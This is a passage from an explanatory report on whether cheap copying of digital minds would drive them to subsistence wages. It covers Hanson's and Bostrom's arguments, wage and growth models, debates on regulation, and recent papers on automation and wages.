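# Malthusian competition among digital minds, and whether coordination and government would prevent it

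## Two pictures of a society of digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. Engineers might build one as an artificial intelligence, or they might create an emulation (often called an "upload" in older texts) by scanning a particular human brain and running a model of its cells and connections. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but economists, philosophers and futurists have argued for decades about how a society of digital minds would work. Most of the argument starts from the fact that software is easy to copy, so the number of digital minds could grow about as fast as factories could make computers. Several writers expect that growth to end in Malthusian competition, in which the population keeps growing until its typical member earns a subsistence wage, just enough to pay for the hardware, energy and cooling that keep a mind running.

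The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the fullest account of a Malthusian society of digital minds. His "ems" (emulations) crowd into a few hot, dense cities, do most of their work in virtual offices, and work perhaps twelve hours of every day they experience, for wages close to what it costs to run them. Hanson pictures a great many small ems because he thinks large-scale coordination is hard. Some of his critics on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this debate took place, instead expect digital minds to live inside large structures with governments. They think a government could set any level of competition it chose among its members, meaning how far a mind has to outperform others to survive and be copied.

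Both pictures allow for cheap copying. They differ over whether anyone would be in a position to restrain it.

### Copying a mind and raising a child

A human worker takes around twenty years to raise and starts with none of the parents' skills. Hanson explains that when an emulation is copied onto a blank computer, the new mind has every memory and habit of the old one, and the two drift apart only as their experiences differ. If one mind spends years learning a trade, a thousand copies made afterward will already know it. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together. He also expects most work to be done by short-lived copies he calls spurs, which begin the day with a task and end or retire when they finish it.

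Copying also removes a limit on population growth. Human populations grow only if a great many people want children, and in rich countries many people want few. A population of digital minds could grow even if only one of them wanted copies. Suppose that one in a thousand does, and that it and its copies double once a month. After ten months there would be 1,024 of them, more than the 999 minds that did not want copies. The hardware would have to keep pace, but monthly doubling is consistent with Hanson's estimate that an economy of emulations would double in size every few weeks, largely because factories could then make labour as quickly as other capital.

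Hanson guessed that emulations would arrive while other forms of AI were still less than halfway to human ability. Progress in AI since 2016 makes that order look unlikely, but this matters little to the dispute, because an AI program can be copied at least as easily as an emulation could be.

### Malthus's argument

Thomas Malthus, an English economist, published the original argument in 1798. When people earn more than they need to live on, they raise more surviving children. The extra people work the same land, and each additional worker adds a little less output than the last, so income per head falls until births only match deaths. A better plough raises incomes for a few generations, but the population then grows until people are about as poor as they were before.

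Hanson holds that most humans before the industrial era, and almost all animals ever, lived near subsistence. Commenters on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a LessWrong post that lists ways of escaping Hanson's forecast, argued at length about this history. One saw very little evidence that most past societies lived close to the limit of what their land could feed. Another replied that income per head barely grew over a million years, as Malthus's theory predicts. Someone else pointed out that Tuscany's population did not return to its 1350 peak until 1850, a strangely slow recovery if population always grows to fill the available space.

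These forum comments don't settle the economic history. But if the Tuscan objection is right, digital minds might fit Malthus's theory better than medieval Italy did. War, plague and bad weather can keep a human population below its limit for centuries because humans take so long to replace their losses. A digital population that doubles in weeks would be back at its limit before the next disaster.

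Another objection concerns the step about shrinking returns. A larger population also has more ideas, more customers for them, and more room for specialisation and large-scale production. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2007), credited the point to Michael Kremer and Julian Simon and thought these gains could easily outweigh the crowding. He imagined a million immortal, sterile hunter-gatherers with plenty of land each, who would never develop the Internet. The argument is hard to fault as an account of the last two centuries, and it gives a reason to expect that a growing population of digital minds would create a good deal of new wealth before it ran short of anything.

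Hanson's claim, however, is about the long run, when physical limits constrain growth. *staving off cosmic malthus* (2009) sets out his argument in a form refined by Anders Sandberg. The resources around us in space are vast but finite and widely scattered. Settlers who leave the solar system can add to those resources only polynomially (as some fixed power of the time elapsed), while population and economies tend to grow exponentially. If ships spread in all directions at a steady speed, the volume they reach grows with the cube of time, so the resources within reach grow at most eightfold between year 1,000 and year 2,000 of the expansion. A population that doubled only once a century would grow 1,024-fold over the same period, so resources per head would fall to 1/128 of their earlier level or less.

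That argument proves that exponential growth has to stop, but not that poverty will stop it, since people might choose to have fewer descendants. Caplan made this point in a reply to Hanson on Econlib (2009). A family that dislikes its income per head can raise it by having fewer children, and can invest the savings in land or other assets that gain value as everyone else multiplies. He granted that such families would become a small fraction of the population, but they would not die out and could stay rich throughout.

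Caplan's families make it easier to see what Hanson is forecasting. In the discussion under *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* he explained that his claims were mostly about median income, the income of the mind in the middle of the distribution, and much less about the average. If one owner held half the world's income and everyone else in a large population lived at subsistence, the median would be at subsistence and the average would be almost twice as high. Caplan later restated the shared ground between them, in another post on Econlib: the humans who remain go on consuming well above subsistence, and the intelligent machines that vastly outnumber them earn only their keep. So a rich minority, even one that includes every living human, is no counterexample. (How wages get down to that level is the business of the next section.)

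The word "subsistence" can also mislead. Hanson's emulations are poor in that they earn barely more than it costs to run them, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and he thinks most of them would find life good. A reader could therefore accept his forecast without knowing whether to be alarmed by it.

### Numbers, independence and competition

Arguments about this future tend to conflate the number of minds, the number of independent decision-makers, and how hard the minds compete. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same, but a phrase like "lots of small ems" seems to describe all three.

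The number of digital minds and the level of competition among them can vary separately. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists, as one escape from the Malthusian outcome, a world where recurring war, disease or natural disaster keeps the population down and leaves survivors with comfortable incomes. One commenter objected that this would keep the worst part of Malthus's story, because much of the population would die before reproducing. There would be few minds in that world, but they would compete fiercely to survive. We can also imagine an enormous population in which every mind has a guaranteed claim to the hardware it runs on, so none has to compete to stay alive.

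The number of minds is also a poor guide to the number of independent decision-makers. Hanson's own scenario has fewer independent actors than the short version of it suggests. Most wages in it go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. This report calls them lineages. Hanson expects lineages to handle finance, legal liability and politics for their members. He also expects firms to be larger than today's, and he thinks strong central rulers would be easier to sustain, since a ruler could run faster than the ruled and fill positions of trust with copies of itself. A world of a trillion minds might therefore have a thousand actors that matter, or fewer. Whether a lineage would behave as one body, as Carl Shulman's idea of a "superorganism" implies, is a harder question, which this report takes up later.

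Other writers doubted that the minds would be separate at all. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel disagreed about Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources. Goertzel, who then chaired an AI company, thought the argument held for a population of distinct AIs competing for resources but seemed to fail for what he called a mindplex, roughly a mind whose parts are themselves minds. Muehlhauser, who ran a research institute on AI safety, did not think Omohundro's conclusion depended on competition. But in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser agreed with Goertzel that a population of fairly distinct competing AIs, as in Hanson's picture, was an unlikely future.

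It is unclear what should count as an individual when judging whether digital minds are poor. A commenter on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* observed that a human is not much richer than a bacterium if one divides the body's energy and food by its number of cells, but vastly richer if one counts the whole organism. The boundaries between digital individuals might be similarly unfamiliar. If a worker is a component of a larger mind and has no wishes of its own, its tiny budget is about as little evidence of poverty as a liver cell's. But a worker that does have its own wishes is no better off for being called a component. Grouping workers into larger individuals may also only move the problem up a level, as another commenter pointed out, since those individuals could compete each other down to subsistence.

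### One authority or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case of unity a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can solve global coordination problems. By this definition, the agency can be of any kind and govern any number of minds. The opposite is a multipolar world, which *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines as a situation in which no single agent takes over. Several independent powers remain, so predicting what happens requires working out how they will interact as well as what each of them wants.

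A singleton can contain the struggle for survival that one might expect only in a multipolar world. Suppose ten billion digital minds live under a single world authority whose only economic policy is to prevent monopoly by breaking up any firm or lineage that grows too large. No local power can defy the authority, so it is a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Firms still undercut one another and copy whichever able workers cost least to run, and wages sink toward subsistence with the government's approval. Now suppose the authority instead grants every existing mind a permanent claim to hardware and requires a licence for each new copy. There are still ten billion minds and one ultimate decision-maker, but the minds no longer have to compete to survive, although they may still compete for status or interesting work.

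Unity gives an authority the power to choose a level of competition, and it may choose a high one. Smaller groups can have a similar power without a singleton. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* includes a world where defence is so much easier than attack that nations, or even tribes and families, can limit their own numbers and hold off everyone else. Hanson rightly answered that this might keep median income high in the nations that did it but would not assure a high median for the world. The other side replied that strong defences would assure one if some further pressure led most nations to limit their populations, and that without such defences every nation would have to agree to limits.

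### Hanson's condition

Hanson allows that institutions could prevent near-subsistence living. In the opening chapter of his book, he expects it to return in the distant future unless a universe-spanning government regulates strongly. In the nearer future, he says, strong global coordination to regulate copying could stop employers from filling the world with low-wage emulations, but it would need strong surveillance, which he considers hard to manage. For the rest of the book, he mostly assumes competitive markets with low regulation. He chooses assumptions because they seem most likely or because they are simple enough to build on, so low regulation is partly a modelling choice.

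Bostrom's version depends on similar conditions. According to *Superintelligence 17*, his forecasts about wages and ownership apply to a world with cheap and rapidly introduced substitutes for human workers, low regulation and strong protection of property. He expects the population to grow until resources run short if each new mind draws its starting resources from a common pool, because selection favours whoever reproduces most. This is avoidable if parents must provide for their offspring from their own resources, but someone has to make and enforce that rule.

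The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether regulation strong enough to matter would arise and last. On that question, Hanson relies on his general view that large-scale coordination is hard. His detailed account of life at subsistence assumes a lack of regulation, so it isn't evidence that governments would fail to act. Hanson himself says that a government could forbid unlimited copying, so a critic who says this isn't disagreeing with him. A few objections don't involve regulation, such as the hope that unknown physics will let economies grow without limit, but they depend on discoveries nobody has made.

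The scope the regulation would need is a severe test for his opponents. It need not cover the universe in the first century, but it must cover every place where someone could run copies and from which they could spread. In the earlier example, it was not enough that 999 of the thousand minds behaved exactly as a regulator would wish.

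## How cheap copying pushes wages down to subsistence

Hanson worked out his argument about wages long before *The Age of Em*. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), he asked what would happen if people learned to emulate brains before they could write human-level AI from scratch. He had spent nine years in AI research and was in his first year of graduate school in economics. His argument requires only a worker, a lender and a market for the worker's labor, and doesn't depend on a tyrant or on anyone having strange motives.

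### The lawyer and her copies

The worker is an upload who practises contract law and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her favourite painting, so the copy would start with only her skills and memories. Hanson supposes that she will agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends largely on whether it can earn enough for some minimum standard of living.

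If contract lawyers earn far more than that minimum, a lender can pay for a new copy's computer brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still have more than the minimum left. Population growth therefore doesn't depend on generous parents, because anyone with money to invest can profit from lending it to create another lawyer.

Hanson then supposes that the lawyer has feelings about copies. She might enjoy their company but dislike competing with them for clients. These feelings change the minimum income at which she would agree to make a copy, but there is still a minimum, and she keeps making copies while lawyers earn more than that. Her copies think as she does, so they make copies too. Competition for clients then pushes fees down until lawyers earn only that minimum.

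Hanson allows that most other lawyers might refuse to copy themselves on these terms. The wage still falls to roughly the lowest that any willing lawyer will accept, provided there are too many willing lawyers for them to conspire to keep fees high. There are then more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their work, and a large share of the profession consists of copies of one lawyer.

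Wages would take longer to fall in trades in which no upload has any training. A lender would pay for a copy to learn the trade only if the wage exceeded the copy's minimum by enough to cover the lessons. Hanson also expected delays because people learn most jobs by working beside others. He thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers because the first uploads would lack good bodies.

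Hanson named two limits at which the fall in wages might stop. At a values limit, almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. At a subsistence limit, uploads can't live on less, because a lower standard of living would reduce their output so much that they couldn't afford even that lower standard. Hanson granted that few people today would work for subsistence wages, so values would stop the fall before that point if they stayed as they are, but he expected selection among copies to change them.

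### What the wage has to cover

Hanson gave a more exact account of the final wage in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Once factories can turn out computers quickly, the wage for each kind of job falls to

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + premium for competition

The hardware cost per hour of work covers renting and running the computer, and it depends on how much the mind rests. Hanson pointed out that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per working hour as one that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. If a computer costs $2 an hour, the copy that rests must earn $6 for each hour of work to break even, while the short-lived copy needs $2.

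In common jobs, the training cost per hour of work is almost zero because many copies share it. Suppose it costs $500,000 to train a specialist, and each copy then works for 10,000 hours. A single specialist would have to charge $50 an hour to recover the cost, but a thousand copies would each have to charge only five cents. In a job that needs only ten specialists, each would have to charge $5, so rare skills could pay noticeably better than common ones.

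The premium is whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same job. A lineage that alone had a certain skill could charge much more than its costs. A rival would have to pay for its own training first, knowing that its arrival would lower the price, so it might stay away unless someone made it worthwhile to enter. In 1994 Hanson compared this to software, which firms often sell for far more than the cost of making another copy. But he told io9 that some ems would offer themselves as open source, free for anyone to copy and ready for any task. If one of those had the right training, other ems would struggle to charge a premium.

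### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose workers in some trade earn $50 an hour, and the hardware for a digital mind that can do the same work costs $2 an hour. This example leaves out training and the premium. Suppose also that the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, so quadrupling the workforce halves the wage. The table shows what happens as copies enter, counting the original workforce as one unit.

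| Workers (original = 1) | Hourly wage | Total wages per hour | Left after hardware at $2 a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | $48 |
| 4 | $25 | $100 | $92 |
| 25 | $10 | $250 | $200 |
| 100 | $5 | $500 | $300 |
| 625 | $2 | $1,250 | $0 |

(The last column charges the original workers for hardware too, as if digital minds had already replaced them.)

Another copy is profitable as long as the wage is above $2, so copying continues until there are 625 times as many workers. The total wage bill is then 25 times larger, and all of it is spent on hardware.

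The amount left after hardware rises at first and then collapses. It peaks at a little over $312, when there are about 156 times as many workers and the wage is $4. Beyond that point each new copy costs the other workers more in lost wages than it adds, but whoever pays for the copy counts only the copy's own earnings. (A lineage that controlled the whole trade would stop copying at the peak.)

The square root is an arbitrary assumption about demand for the work, and it affects the number of minds much more than how they live. If doubling the number of workers halved the wage, the workforce would stop growing at 25 times its original size, and the total wage bill would not grow. Each worker would still earn $2 an hour, because the cost of a copy determines what each one earns.

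### Copying in a model of economic growth

The illustration covers one trade in an economy that otherwise stands still. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put copying into a standard model of a whole growing economy. He wrote output as

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α at 0.25, for example, 1% more labour yields about 0.25% more output. Labour is the number of human workers, H, plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them, U. Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, while the intelligent machines take their places.

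While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. As computers get cheaper, it eventually pays to build some. Investors can then spend money on a computer that runs ordinary software or on one that runs a worker. If one of these paid better, they would put their money into it until the returns were equal, so the wage of a machine worker has to match what an ordinary computer earns:

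wage = (I + d) × P

P is the price of a computer, I is the interest rate investors demand, and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. The owner must cover both the interest and the computer's lost value. Suppose computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous rate of about 35% a year, and investors want 65% because the economy is growing so fast (Hanson doesn't give a figure for interest). A mind running on a $10,000 computer must then earn $10,000 a year. Two years later the same computer costs $5,000, and the wage is $5,000 a year. The wage is the same whether the mind is free and repays a loan or belongs to someone who collects its earnings.

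The growth rate of output before and after machine workers appear is

before: (a + α × h + γ × d) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

after: (a + (α + γ) × d) ÷ (1 − β − α − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology and h is the growth rate of the human population. Hanson chose what he considered conservative values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology improving at 1% a year, population growing at 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years. The first formula gives (1 + 0.375 + 0.7) ÷ 0.48, or about 4.3% a year. The second gives (1 + 9.4) ÷ 0.23, or about 45% a year, which doubles the economy every 18 months.

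Growth speeds up for two reasons. Labour now depends on computers that quickly get cheaper, rather than on a slowly growing human population. The economy can also use its output to make more workers, who make more output, and this feedback lowers the denominator from 0.48 to 0.23.

The same figures imply how fast the number of minds must grow. In this model the wage is proportional to output per worker, so wages grow at the growth rate of output minus that of the workforce. Before machine workers, output grows at 4.3% a year and the workforce at 1.5%, so wages rise by 2.8% a year. Afterward, output grows at 45% a year while wages fall at 35%, so the number of minds must grow at about 80% a year. If those rates lasted ten years, output would grow about 90-fold, the number of minds would grow about 2,900-fold, and the wage would fall to 1/32 of its starting level.

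Hanson got these results partly by leaving things out. In his model, factories can make any kind of capital instantly, nothing wears out, and computer prices fall steadily forever, which no physical technology can sustain. He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering the human share of labour's contribution from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and a slightly larger drop left the model with no steady growth rate. The particular growth rates deserve little trust when such a small change affects them so much. In defence of fast growth, Hanson also cited his own projection from historical trends, but its median prediction was that the economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, which hasn't happened.

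The equal-returns condition is much more robust than the growth rates because it requires only that investors be free to build whichever machines pay best. Hanson's model also accounts for the natural objection that two centuries of machinery have raised wages. In a further version, he divided work into many kinds of job, with machines first taking those where humans have the smallest advantage. Each job a machine takes makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so human wages can rise for a long time before they fall. By one of his estimates, machines could then go from doing a quarter of the job types to three quarters in only four years.

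### Low pay, cheap living and rich owners

A wage that halves every two years would ruin a human with no other income, but it may change very little for a digital mind, because the computer it runs on gets cheaper just as fast. In Hanson's model, its wage always pays for the same amount of hardware. Hanson told io9 that even spectacular virtual surroundings would cost little compared to running the brain that enjoys them.

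Electricity and cooling might not get cheaper as quickly as computers. The model does not include energy as a separate cost, but if chips kept getting cheaper while power did not, power would become most of the cost of running a mind, and wages would stop falling near the price of that power. The mind would still have little or nothing left after paying for it.

Meanwhile, the income of anyone who owned a constant fraction of the economy's capital would have grown about 90-fold over the same ten years. In 1994, Hanson therefore advised people to save more and diversify, for example by selling a share of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. A human who did this could stop working and keep getting richer. He recognised that many people wouldn't diversify and would later want politicians to fix their mistake. In the io9 interview, he said that humans without assets "may or may not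 get charity from other humans."

Some human wages might hold up as well. Rich people may want certain services from a human, if only for the status of having a human servant. Hanson worked out a case in which such jobs keep a fifth of labour's original weight in production. Human wages then rise with total output, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. But this helps only humans, because digital minds by definition can't do these jobs.

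### Hardware, lenders and willing lineages

Hanson's argument requires many computers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's computing capacity for AI in 2025 at about 10^22 operations per second. In 1994 Hanson supposed, for illustration, that an emulated brain would need 10^15 operations per second to run at human speed. At that rate, all of this capacity could run about ten million minds, or one for every 800 people alive, which could hardly depress wages across the whole economy. But a population of ten million that grew at 80% a year would outnumber humans in less than nine years.

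A shortage of hardware would slow the fall in wages but wouldn't help the minds much. Suppose that in the earlier illustration there were only enough computers for 100 times the original workforce. The wage would stay at $5, but lenders who wanted to run more workers would bid up the rent on a computer from $2 to $5. The chip owners would get the extra $3, and minds could keep it only if they owned their own hardware. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automates the economy, more computing power for a task likewise amounts to more "digital workers" doing it, so a limit on computing power also limits the workforce.

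A copy that owed the price of its own brain might default, so lenders would need some assurance of repayment. Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse loans to any lineage with a deliberate defaulter in it, or lend to the lineage as a whole. A legal system that banned such terms would make copying slower and more expensive, at least for minds that weren't someone's property.

The argument needs only a few willing lineages, because the wage depends on the least demanding capable worker and hardly at all on the typical one. Suppose that in the illustration most minds insist on $40 an hour and a handful will accept $3. Copies of that handful will fill the trade at $3, with about 278 times the original workforce. If all of them withdrew and the next most willing minds wanted $10, the wage would be $10. Minds' own preferences would therefore keep wages up only if nearly every capable mind held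 out. As Hanson acknowledged, though, a thousand copies of one mind might think too much alike for creative work, which would protect some trades from a takeover by one lineage.

### What happens when the law sets the wage

Hanson's lawyer keeps making copies unless someone stops her by force. The bioethicist James Hughes thought governments ought to prevent the copying. He had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg*, and he and Hanson argued about it by email in 2006. Hanson and Hughes (2007) spend many pages of *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* on whether Hanson was recommending this future or only forecasting it, and Hanson insisted that it was a forecast.

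Hughes and Hanson disagreed less about economics than their tone suggests. Hughes pointed out that wages depend on minimum-wage and safety laws as well as on the supply of labour, and asked why, by Hanson's reasoning, population control wasn't the only way to raise human wages. One answer follows from Hanson's growth model, although he didn't use it in the debate. Human wages can rise without population control because the economy usually grows faster than the human population, but copies can multiply faster than any economy grows. Hanson replied instead that any law that raised upload wages far above the cost of an upload would prevent most uploads from ever existing. Hughes agreed, and compared this to the way compulsory schooling turned children from cheap labour into an expense, which gave parents less reason to have many.

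In the illustration, a legal minimum wage of $10 an hour would limit the trade to 25 times its original size instead of 625 times, so 96% of the minds that free entry would have produced would never exist. Hughes could accept this because he thought merely possible people have no rights. Hanson was inclined to think that creating a life worth living is good, and counted the missing minds as a drawback of high wages.

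Hanson also doubted that such a law would hold. He imagined a businessman, John Smith, who needs 10,000 workers when an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100. If Smith obeys the law, he pays $1 million a year in wages. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently. Both men thought the rules would also have to be global.

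Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages more than tenfold, from perhaps $1 a year to $10, because the temptation to cheat grows with the legal wage. He concluded that wages would be very low by today's standards in any case. That's true, but the right comparison is with the cost of running a mind. A mind that costs $1 a year to run and earns $10 spends only a tenth of its income on staying alive, and most humans who have ever lived would have envied that. So if regulation could raise wages tenfold, it could lift digital minds well above subsistence. Hanson's tenfold limit was also a guess, as he gave no calculation for it.

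### Would human wages fall too?

Most recent economics on this subject is about human wages. Philip Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that theory alone can't settle whether they would rise or fall. He defines full automation as machines being able to produce everything people consume for less than humans now earn for the labour in it. In almost any model, output would then rise greatly and the share of it paid as wages would shrink. But total wages are output multiplied by that share, so if output rose 100-fold and labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would be ten times higher.

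Trammell finds that the result depends mostly on whether machines replace workers perfectly or workers still gain a little from having more machines, and on whether doubling every input would double output.

| If all inputs double, output | Machines replace workers perfectly | Workers still gain a little from more machines |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | wages fall | unclear |
| doubles | unclear | wages rise |
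| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

People often argue that once a robot can do their job for a few cents of electricity, nobody will hire them at a decent wage. Trammell replies that this assumes the case in the top row, where having many robots leaves each worker with less land, minerals or other inputs to work with. He thinks the middle row is a reasonable approximation for now, because only a small share of output currently goes to pay for natural resources.

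He also describes how wages could fall in the middle row. Capital can be tools that help workers or machines that replace them. If the machines improve much faster than the tools, investors move their money into machines and workers are left with fewer tools, so wages can fall toward zero. Something close to this happens in Hanson's model, where wages fall because computers get cheaper faster than other capital does. If computer prices stopped falling, wages in that model would level off.

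In a discussion below the post, Matthew Barnett, who had also written an article on AI and wages, said he found the conditions for wages below human subsistence fairly plausible. Trammell took no position on the likely outcome but said he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because of the shift of capital away from workers' tools.

His argument is less hopeful for digital minds than for humans. In his case of perfect replacement in the middle row, investors fund robots and ordinary equipment until both earn the same return. Wages stay high if a robot takes a lot of capital to build, but a worker's wage then equals the rent on that capital, as in Hanson's equal-returns condition. If the rent is $30 an hour, a human and a digital mind doing the same job both earn $30. The human keeps the money, while the digital mind owes all of it for its hardware. So human wages could hold steady, or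 even rise, while every copied mind lived at subsistence.

Other papers from 2025 are mostly consistent with this. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* describes a growth model by Restrepo in which machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker. The paper then changes his assumption that this cost is the same for all kinds of task. Moravec's paradox is that seeing, walking and handling objects take far more computation than mathematics and logic. If automating physical work is expensive enough, humans could keep doing it for a long time, and labour could keep a share of income as the economy grew.

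*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which human wages fall to zero under full automation. This follows directly from its assumption that human labour has zero weight in production, since nobody would pay for work that adds nothing to output. But Trammell and Restrepo are still trying to find out whether human work would add nothing. Trammell also criticises Korinek and Suh's estimate that wages would level off at a low figure. He says it depends on an arbitrary choice about what to hold constant as machines become perfect replacements, and that other choices could give almost any answer.

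### The dream time

Hanson thinks today's high incomes are temporary even if nobody ever copies a mind. He argued this in the essay "This is the Dreamtime" and revisited it fifteen years later in *Dreamtime Drift*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He expects our distant descendants to resemble our distant ancestors in several ways, with slower growth, more fragmented societies and incomes closer to subsistence. We live in a brief period between the two, when wealth has grown faster than population. He still held this view in 2025, when The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* reported him explaining why civilisation may be in its "dream time".

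Part of the argument is that finite resources cannot support exponential growth forever. In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) calls it physically impossible to sustain current growth rates for another ten thousand years. An economy that doubled every 16 years, as in his growth model before machine workers, would grow by a factor of about 10^188 in that time. Once economic growth slows, population growth may catch up with it.

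Small families could prevent that, as Caplan argued, but Hanson points to exceptions such as the Hutterites, a religious group in North America whose families averaged nine children for a century. If their descendants keep the same habits, they will eventually make up most of the population. That assumption is much less certain than the arithmetic, because children would have to keep wanting what their parents wanted for many generations, despite exposure to other ideas from the society around them.

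In 1994, Hanson thought this process was too slow to matter for some time. He expected the economy to grow faster than the human population could, so income per person would keep rising until someone invented artificial wombs or the economy ran out of raw materials or new ideas. Digital minds would let population growth overtake economic growth much sooner.

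## What hard competition would do to the minds themselves

Hanson expected copying to change what minds want as well as what they earn, because the minds willing to work for the lowest pay would be copied the most. Competition might also eliminate love, curiosity and even consciousness if minds without them earned more.

A population evolves when its members differ, their offspring resemble them, and some of the differences affect how many offspring they have. Digital minds would meet all of these conditions. Engineers' edits and different training would make them differ. A copy would inherit even what its original learned last week, whereas human genes don't transmit what a parent has learned. The number of copies would depend on earnings, as it did for Hanson's lawyer.

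In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that digital minds could evolve even with almost no random copying errors for selection to work on. They could nearly eliminate such errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. But he thought new kinds of mind would still appear as individuals learned, acquired new abilities or combined parts of themselves with parts of others. A society could prevent this only by banning nearly all experiment and reform. Even a ban would come too late, because some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to make more.

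All this could happen much faster than human evolution. Since copies need no childhood, Bostrom thought a population of digital minds could double in days or less. Useful variations would also come faster, because engineers could look for them deliberately. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander pointed out that researchers could test a change on thousands of copies of one mind and reload any that it killed. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* explained that licence fees could pay for the research. If an edited mind did the same work with 10% less computing power, its copies could take over an industry, and the researchers could collect perhaps 5% of the industry's wages.

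Even a small difference in growth rate would change which minds are most common. Suppose that minds without hobbies double in number every month, while minds that spend some of their earnings on hobbies multiply by only 1.9. If one mind in a thousand starts without hobbies, minds without hobbies will make up half the population after about 135 months, or a little over eleven years, and 99.9% of it after another eleven. If each step took a human generation of 25 years instead of a month, reaching half would take about 3,400 years.

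Selection could make digital minds poor, make them suffer, end their consciousness, or reduce their variety, and an argument that it would do one of these often doesn't show that it would do the others. Hanson's account of wages, for example, is an argument only that they would be poor. Poor minds could be content, as some monks are, and minds that weren't poor could still suffer if someone else had the power to cause them pain. Minds that stopped being conscious couldn't suffer, however little they earned. If a trillion copies of one cheerful mind did all the work, the minds would have lost their variety but would still be conscious and happy.

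### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. Part of his reply is that observers can only find themselves on planets where evolution produced observers, so our history is poor evidence of how evolution usually goes. He also describes two futures in which life keeps getting more complex while most of what people value disappears. He claims only that we have no good grounds for confidence that these futures won't happen.

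In "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. A mind that does its own arithmetic must then compete with minds that rent time on a specialised module to do their accounts. Its rivals later rent their language skills too, and finally the module that makes decisions about their lives. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and the others come under pressure to conform. Minds that do everything themselves lose out over time, and eventually the economy may have no place for anything that resembles a person.

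Bostrom compares the remaining networks to corporations, which most of us value only for what they do for people. If neither the modules nor the networks were conscious, the society would be rich and inventive but would contain nobody who could benefit from it.

This scenario depends on a mind's parts earning more when they are traded separately, and Bostrom allowed that they may not. A mathematics module might have to be tailored to the language module it works with, and both to the module that directs them. If so, the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. Economists face a similar question about why firms do some work themselves instead of buying it all on the market, and Bostrom pointed to Ronald Coase's classic paper on it.

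It also depends on an assumption about consciousness that the economics doesn't support. A market pays for what a mind does. If a mind could do the same things without experience, selection wouldn't preserve experience, but would remove it only if producing it used resources. Nobody knows whether it does. In the comments on Caplan's review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, Hanson told a reader that we know of no "self-awareness" part of the brain that could be removed while the rest kept working.

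Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", needs neither assumption. Minds stay whole and conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work, because leisure gives no competitive advantage. Humans enjoy jokes, games, art and friendship because such tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and Bostrom questions whether those tastes will stay useful. In this scenario experience would lose its variety, but the minds would suffer only if they disliked the work, and selection might favour minds that don't.

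Leisure activities might survive because they advertise a mind's abilities. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to bear the burden of it, and human wit and music may work in a similar way. Bostrom doubted that this would be enough to preserve them. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly might certify its abilities using fewer resources than the mind would need to show them by writing a poem. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which rival Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their own wealth.

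Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they stay conscious and keep interests beyond work. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive without falling in number but become a shrinking share of a growing population, like Caplan's rich families with few children. Bostrom considers even the second outcome a disaster, because their competitors would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. People who care how much good life the universe contains will agree, but someone who only wants good lives to continue could be satisfied with a thriving minority. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could prevent both outcomes.

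### From "less productive" to "eliminated"

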